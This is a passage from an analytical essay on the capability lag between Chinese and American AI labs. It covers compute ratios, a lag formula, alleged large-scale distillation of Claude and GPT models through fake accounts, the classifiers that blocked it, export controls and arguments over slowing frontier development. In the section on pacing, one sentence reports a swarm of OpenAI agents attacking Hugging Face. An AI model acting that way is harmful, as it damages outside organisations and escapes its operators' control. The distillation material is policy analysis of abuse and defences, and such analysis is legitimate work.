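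There is some reason to doubt that Moonshot does more with less compute. According to scaling01, the head of Cursor, which makes programming software, said that Claude Opus and GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's own model of 1.5 trillion parameters. If that applies to Opus 4.8, as scaling01 thinks, Moonshot needed almost twice as many parameters to compete with it. The comparison is incomplete without the number of parameters Opus uses per token.

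### The advantage of following

OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, but the model showed that step-by-step reasoning worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, which saves a lot of compute because a leading lab uses so much of its compute on experiments.

Chinese labs also learn from one another's publications. K3's full-attention layers compress their cache with a technique from DeepSeek-V2. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues published Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. Moonshot adapted it for a model with a trillion parameters, as *Kimi K2* (2025) describes, and DeepSeek later used it to train V4. The leading American labs publish much less about their best models, so labs trying to catch up often have to work out their methods from how the models behave.

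Followers also benefit because the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls every year. Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | training compute needed to predict text equally well | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | training compute needed for the same general capability | about 6 times (1 to 50) |
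| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | training compute that later models need to catch up with a level the frontier has already reached | 16 to 60 times |

At the lowest of these rates, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. At MIRI's rates, it would take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking.

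MIRI's catch-up rate is the closest to a Chinese lab's situation, but it includes more than better algorithms. If a later model was trained on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. The catch-up rate therefore already includes the benefit of distillation, and adding a separate estimate for distillation would count that benefit twice.

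The Chinese labs' own figures for the basic stages of training look more like the lowest rate. Moonshot's factor of 2.5 covers the year between K2 and K3. DeepSeek's small V4-Flash, before post-training, beat V3.2 on most tests. Its training run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about a quarter less than DeepSeek had used more than a year earlier for V3, the model that V3.2 builds on. This comparison understates DeepSeek's progress, because the lab trained a small model on an unusually large amount of text to make it cheap to run.

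DeepSeek says that after post-training, V4-Flash was comparable to GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests when given more time to reason. GPT-5.2 was then only about four months old, and even the earlier GPT-5 had taken about 26 times as much compute as V4-Flash's pre-training, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. So if Chinese labs catch up at anything like MIRI's rates, most of the gain probably comes in post-training, which is also where distillation helps most.

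### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then distilled them into a single model.

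In that process the student writes an answer, and the software compares the probability that student and teacher give to every possible next token:

loss = sum of student probability × ln(student probability / teacher probability)

The loss is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, and the student gave each 50% while the teacher gave them 90% and 10%, the loss would be 0.51. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

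A Chinese lab can't do this with Claude or GPT-6, because customers receive text and not the full set of probabilities. It can instead train its model to imitate the text, or have the American model grade the Chinese model's answers, which scaling01 also counts as distillation. Text conveys less per token than the probabilities would, but it can still teach the Chinese model how to break down a hard problem or when to use a tool. The American model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the steps as well as the result.

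In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that distillation lets a lab extract abilities that an American developer produced through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

Distillation does not give a lab the teacher model's weights, its architecture or the chips to serve customers. It also can't replace pre-training. Anthropic's accusations cover about 200 million exchanges, each a request and a reply. Even at a generous average of 5,000 tokens per exchange, these would total a trillion tokens, or 3% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. The student model also can't copy skills that the teacher refuses to demonstrate, such as developing cyberattacks.

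### The accusations and the defences

In February 2026, Just Security reports, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through a combined 16 million exchanges. In September it accused seven of doing so on a much larger scale. The White House has also accused Chinese labs of distilling American models.

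The February figures below are from The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*, and the September ones are from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
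| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |

The September report also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Moonshot had relied on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that DeepSeek had done the same for an October update of V4.1-Flash.

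Moonshot denies having built its models through distillation. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those changes can't explain why K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because the two models have the same architecture. Moonshot must have achieved that gain in training, which could have involved its own reinforcement learning, distillation or both.

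Outsiders can't verify the accusations either. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that nobody has independently published account records, server logs or training data that would confirm them. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the accused labs, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, both companies can see who uses their services, and they made similar accusations separately. Large-scale distillation by at least some Chinese labs seems likely, but its effect is far less certain. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic could not quantify them precisely.

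Both companies tightened their defences from September. In October Anthropic described new classifiers, programs that detect suspicious use, and said early evidence showed falls of 90% to 99% in both the data that distillers collected and the reasoning text they extracted. It had also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they can't include any distillation it failed to detect.

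Chinese researchers also say it has become harder to get training data from American models. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026) reports that some told the technology site 36Kr they now needed about ten attempts to get data that once took one. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are hiring specialists in fields such as medicine and law to write training material instead. Chinese developers quoted by the Korean broadcaster SBS say American models now give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. Employees of Chinese labs said it was becoming almost impossible to get the full reasoning of the best American models.

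The defences have also shifted distillation to other companies' models. After Anthropic's measures, the labs reportedly turned to OpenAI. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes a rush to Google's models in December. A source quoted in cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* says Moonshot now makes more use of models from Google and Meta. Total distillation has therefore probably fallen by less than Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99%.

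### How much of the closeness distillation explains

The only published estimate in months of how much distillation reduces the lag comes from DeepSeek. On 25 November The Information reported, citing one source, that DeepSeek had internally estimated that the lag would grow to nine months, from three to six now, if American companies blocked distillation completely. That implies distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. DeepSeek's researchers are well placed to judge, but the report gives neither their method nor how long the lag would take to grow. Their figure for the current lag is also shorter than the eight months that CAISI measured for V4 Pro.

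Reports of delays suggest that the effect is not trivial. One of Reuters' sources said that Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5 in November partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on rented chips came in the same month, so it is hard to say how much of the delay each caused.

The alleged number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab benefited from them. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot had the better model in both October and November. Either the content of the exchanges matters much more than their number, or a lab's own work matters more than both.

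*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distilling its models. ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it made none of the Chinese models that led the comparisons above. This fits the view that distillation matters a great deal, though one company is weak evidence, and ByteDance may have had other priorities.

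scaling01 looks for the effect in the speed of progress. If Chinese labs merely followed the American path some months later, their scores should rise at the same pace as American scores had risen earlier. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese scores have instead risen faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, and Moonshot and Z.ai reached higher peak rates than any American lab. They did so with less compute. Large-scale distillation starting around then would explain it.

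The analyst doesn't put much weight on this argument. One objection is that gains become harder near the top of an index with a maximum score. Correcting for that did not remove the difference, but other explanations remain:

- Catching up is easier than leading, because the frontier shows where to go.
- Labs can train for the kinds of tasks in the index.
- Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, so choosing them exaggerates the general pace.
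- The period is short and includes few models.

The ECI also shows no such catch-up. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gained 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. If distillation had greatly raised general capability, Moonshot should be improving at least as fast as OpenAI. scaling01 concludes that there are several causes and that Chinese labs are catching up only on particular kinds of tasks.

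scaling01 suggests that a better test would be to compare models on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. American models usually refuse to help with these, so a model distilled from them can learn little about these subjects. A lab that depends on distillation should be further behind in these areas than in others.

The evidence for the distillation theory is mixed so far. In the British simulation of an attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, although its coding scores were close to those of Opus 4.8. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, whereas the theory predicts a larger gap in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2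 also did badly on PortBench, whose programming tasks should not trigger refusals from American models. A large gap on the network attack may therefore reflect how hard and unfamiliar the task is.

A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. A researcher could give two copies of a pre-trained open-weight model the same amount of post-training, using an American model's answers for only one of them. Testing both copies on new, unpublished tasks would show how much the answers help, at least for that model. The researcher would need the American company's permission. OpenAI, for example, generally forbids customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

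The defences introduced since September allow a rougher test. If distillation has been important, Chinese models trained since then should lose more ground on tasks that American models answer freely than on tasks they refuse. A chip shortage should slow progress on both, so comparing the two could help separate the effects, even though the chip rules changed in the same autumn. K3.1 Pro is unsuitable for this comparison because Moonshot chose to limit its cyber skills.

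## How a compute shortage turns into months, and where the lag may go

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute falls only months behind because frontier AI advances so quickly. Every year, the leading labs use several times more compute and get more out of each FLOP. If the compute of the lab that is behind grows at a similar rate, that lab will soon have as much as the leader has today.

### From a ratio to a delay

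Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods that use it. Suppose the leader's compute grows g times a year and better methods make each FLOP a times as productive every year. The leader's effective compute then grows g × a times a year. The follower uses the same methods but has only 1/r of the leader's compute, so it matches the level the leader reached L years ago, where L satisfies

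(g × a)^L = r

Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

L = ln r / ln(g × a)

If r is 10, g is 5 and a is 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If a is 16, effective compute grows 80-fold a year and the lag is about 6 months.

A g of 5 is slightly high, since OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an older finding that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, close to an a of 3. The 16 is the low end of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's catch-up rate, which includes the benefit of distillation. The formula still works with a catch-up rate, because it depends only on how quickly the follower's compute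 requirement for reaching an old frontier level falls.

The table gives the lag in months when g is 5.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's (r) | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 times | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 16 times | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 times | 17 | 14 | 11 |

The lag grows slowly as the ratio rises. With an a of 3, going from 5 times to 50 times adds only 10 months.

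In a similar calculation described by ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress found that a 16-fold American compute advantage gives a lead of about 13 months, and estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Halving the lag in the formula means replacing r with its square root, so this implies a fourfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which uses different evidence, guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

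The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured on the ECI. The match is encouraging, but the ratio of 16 is uncertain. Ratios of 5 and 50 are also defensible and give lags of 7 and 17 months before accounting for distillation.

A follower that adopts each new method m years late falls further behind:

L = (ln r + m × ln a) / ln(g × a)

If a is 3, a follower that learns of every method three months late falls only a little over one month further behind, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. Some delay is unavoidable. Epoch AI points out that even if a lab understood a rival's innovation on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, its methods would be as far behind as its models. The a would then cancel out, leaving a lag of ln r / ln g, or 17 months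 for a tenfold compute gap.

### How far to trust the formula

The least realistic assumption is that ability depends only on effective compute. Meta's AI lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025, but Anthropic's models were better. Labs waste compute, choose poor data or pursue research ideas that fail. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating the typical gap between two countries' AI industries than the gap between two labs.

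The assumption that both sides gain equally from shared methods is also doubtful. According to Epoch AI, some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the leader more. One example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. But a follower might gain more because, according to ChinaTalk, leading labs pay a premium for the newest training data and practice environments, which the sellers offer to others months later for much less.

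The lag also lengthens when frontier training compute grows more slowly, because the same difference in ability then represents more months of American progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4's, 29 months earlier. That implies a g of 1.6 a year, and with an a of 3, a tenfold gap would become a lag of 18 months. The final runs probably understate g, since OpenAI moved so much compute into experiments and post-training, but a slowdown in American spending could lengthen the lag.

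The formula gives the backward-looking lag if g is the past growth of American compute, and the forward-looking lag if g is the future growth of Chinese compute. If Chinese compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap would mean a forward-looking lag of 14 months, while the backward-looking lag would still be 10 months. Tighter chip controls can therefore slow Chinese labs for some time before the usual estimates of the lag show it.

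### Do the export controls work?

Critics of the controls point to how short the lag is. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the United States three years or more ahead in late 2022, when the first controls took effect. The lead then shrank to months, and in July 2026 it seemed to shrink to weeks. The Business Times reports that China's gains raise questions about the usefulness of the restrictions. It also reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, pointing to the 3 percent gap on LiveBench, doubts American technological supremacy will last.

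If Chinese and American labs use the same methods, a tenfold compute gap should produce a lag of about 10 months, and even a 50-fold gap only 17. A lag of months therefore doesn't show that export controls failed. Their effect is the difference between the actual lag and the lag that would exist without them. If Chinese labs would otherwise have had a third of the American labs' compute instead of a tenth, the controls account for about 5 of the 10 months.

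Nobody knows what the US–China compute ratio would have been without export controls. The four largest American technology companies spend about ten times as much on capex as Alibaba and Tencent, so a large gap might exist even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted. But Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could, since Alibaba asked for far more American chips than it was allowed to buy. The two sides would mainly need to settle whether Chinese companies would have bought two or three times as much compute without the controls, but they seldom discuss this.

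Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a different criticism in May 2025. He called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales, so it has a reason to oppose them, but the claim is plausible given how much of the Chinese market domestic chips now hold.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, replies that China began its big chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic isn't neutral either, but its reply fits how the Chinese government held back H200 imports in favour of domestic chips.

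Nvidia's argument also applies to only some of the controls. Restricting Nvidia's sales raises demand for Huawei's chips, but restricting memory and chip-making tools limits how many Huawei can make. Huawei and its Chinese rivals are already short of memory, so more demand would lead to few additional chips now. It would bring them money for research and new factories, which could matter in several years.

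Supporters of export controls say the lag would be shorter without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took this position soon after DeepSeek released R1, arguing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. Anthropic now attributes the short lag to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation.

The controls also took years to have much effect, because Chinese labs could still buy weakened Nvidia chips and rent better ones abroad. The delay is real, but it makes the case for the controls hard to disprove, because supporters can blame any short lag on a loophole that is still open.

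War on the Rocks takes a middle position, arguing that distillation makes chip controls insufficient on their own. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. Anthropic argues that a chip shortage would hamper distillation too, because training on another model's answers takes compute.

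Supporters have a better argument, which is that compute limits how many copies of a model China can run. scaling01 notes that in an all-out race it would matter whether a country had a million Blackwells or only older chips, since chips determine how many copies can work at once and how fast. A country with a tenth of the compute can run roughly a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding model, even if its model is only months behind. Moonshot faced this limit on a small scale in July, when it ran short of capacity for Kimi K3 within two days. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that K3 has to run on sophisticated chips, almost all of which come from American companies.

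### What evidence would separate the two sides

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies rented about 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents they could use at the end of 2025. If the remote access rule cut off all of this rented compute and they replaced none of it, the American advantage in compute would grow by a factor of 1.6, adding about 2 months to the lag when a is 3. A lab that had rented two-thirds of its compute would fall about 5 months further behind.

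If the rule works, labs that relied on rented chips should lose ground during 2027 to labs that own theirs. If Chinese compute falls and the lag doesn't grow, compute matters less than the supporters think. An analyst has to track both Chinese compute and the lag, because smuggled chips might replace rented ones. The average effect will be hard to see, since the uncertainty in a single model's ECI score corresponds to almost 4 months.

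American labs tightened their defences against distillation in the same autumn, so a slowdown at Chinese labs could come from that or from a shortage of chips. ByteDance may help to separate the two causes, because it rented a lot of computing power abroad but reportedly avoided distilling rivals' models. If ByteDance slowed down, that would suggest the chip shortage was the cause.

Nvidia's claim that export controls help Huawei can only be tested while Chinese companies are free to buy American chips. If their orders for Huawei's chips then fell sharply, the controls had been helping Huawei. The Chinese government's import limits have so far prevented that test. Benchmarks don't measure how many copies of a model China can run, but waiting lists, prices and the amount of text Chinese labs process for customers would give some idea.

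### Forecasts

scaling01's forward-looking lag of 11 months, calculated in July, rests on a trend line for Chinese models that reaches Claude Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027. The 90% band around the trend runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, or 8.7 to 14.4 months after Anthropic announced the model. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai get there sooner, on 23 and 31 December 2026.

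The dates are less certain than the band suggests, because it ignores the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's ECI score. The analyst estimated that score at 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace of about 14 points a year, reaching 166 would take about four months longer than reaching 161. The forecast may also have come true already with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which doesn't yet appear to have an ECI score.

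In scaling01's projection from the ECI, the Chinese trend never catches up with the American one. In the same analyst's projection from Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, and Chinese models have since fallen well behind on Artificial Analysis's index, though partly because the index was revised.

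Mozilla's September report also implies that the gap will close. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Mozilla used estimates from METR, a research non-profit, of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and open-weight models currently lag by 4.4 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla's chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

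The lag can shrink for a while without reaching zero. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese report that ByteDance's Zhang Yiming told staff distilling Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake. In the formula, the lag reaches zero only if r, adjusted for all efficiency gains, falls to 1. Distillation can't produce abilities that the American model lacks. To catch up, Chinese labs would need about as much compute as American ones, or better methods of their own.

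Forecasts of a longer lag assume that Chinese labs lose these advantages. The nine-month figure that Tom's Hardware reported in November assumes that American labs block distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that without distillation the gap could almost double from the three to six months that researchers estimate. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if Washington also closes the loopholes for chips.

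Anthropic's range is ambitious, and chip controls and better defences against distillation would probably not be enough to reach its upper half. The paper cites a study in which stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With shared methods, that advantage would produce a lag of less than 11 months. The lag would rise to 18 months only if Chinese labs learned nothing from American ones.

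### What could widen or narrow the lag

The formula gives a rough size for several possible changes. The table assumes g = 5 and a = 3 and compares each change with Chinese compute at the end of 2025.

| Change | Effect on the American advantage | Change in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| American labs block distillation worth a fourfold gain | 4 times larger | +6 months |
| Chinese labs lose all compute rented abroad | 1.6 times larger | +2 months |
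| The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong enter service | 1.2 times smaller | −1 month |
| American labs give up half their compute | 2 times smaller | −3 months |

The first row shows why distillation is so important to the forecasts, though its fourfold gain is the least certain number in the table. The third row suggests that H200 sales on the scale discussed so far would help Chinese labs only modestly. Larger sales could help more, and political pressure may lead to them. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China can respond to tighter controls by restricting rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need.

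Chinese-made chips are unlikely to narrow the lag soon. The AI Futures Project forecast that SMIC would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that its chips would be expensive and behind the frontier. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, halves between 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI thinks the gap between US and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

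AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect than any of these. Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to benefit most because they can run more copies of the best models, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same. This speedup may already be happening. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

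The effect on the lag in months depends on whether the new methods spread. If they stay secret, Chinese labs fall further behind. If they spread immediately and raise a from 3 to 9, a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of 7 months instead of 10. The shorter lag would not be a real gain for China, because the American advantage in effective compute would still be tenfold and each month of lag would represent a larger difference in ability.

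### Why the number matters to pacing

The size of the lag has become part of the argument over whether American labs have time to slow down. In September, Amodei proposed that they take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. His two reasons were the faster progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

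In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

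This limit depends on the forward-looking lag. If American labs stopped completely and China carried on as before, Chinese labs would catch up once that lag had passed, which would take 11 months on scaling01's July estimate. If American labs continued at half speed, Chinese labs would take 22 months to catch up, but American labs would have made only 11 months' worth of progress by then. Either way, the slowdown would gain 11 months. Amodei's year or two is longer than that and would use up the whole lead.

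China might not carry on as before, though, because its labs depend on American ones. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk bases its case for slowing down on this dependence. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months to test it, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might barely change. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead, but because of the logarithm in the formula, giving up even half of that compute would shrink it by only about 3 months, provided American compute kept growing afterwards. A lasting freeze would shrink the lead far more.

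Opponents of a slowdown think the US has no time for one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, argued that "every month counts" when the lead is only six to nine months (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). He drew the same conclusion after Kimi K3 appeared to have almost caught up, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. President Trump has similarly said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

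Qian doubts that any lead would change these people's minds. People in Washington said stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but when Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is anxiety more than capability. People who fear losing to China can always find another Chinese advantage, such as electricity or the number of engineers, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last.

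Sacks's remarks fit Qian's description, since he opposed slowing down both when the lead was six to nine months and when it seemed almost gone. The formula adds a practical reason for doubt. With an a of 3, each additional four months of lead requires multiplying the compute ratio by about 2.5, and a two-year lead would require a ratio of 225. Chips alone will therefore probably take a long time to give politicians a comfortable lead.

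Amodei's argument offers a way to choose a threshold, because the lead has to cover the intended delay plus a margin for error. A government could say in advance that it will allow a six-month slowdown if the forward-looking lag is twelve months. This rule would answer Qian's question, but it would depend on a forecast that could be off by several months.

A larger American lead might also make it harder to reach an agreement with China, even though global coordination is the last of Amodei's three steps. Anthropic, however, believes that safety talks are most promising when America is far ahead. Bauschard asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American advantage. Stan reports that China first responded to Amodei's essay by calling the plan a Cold War script.
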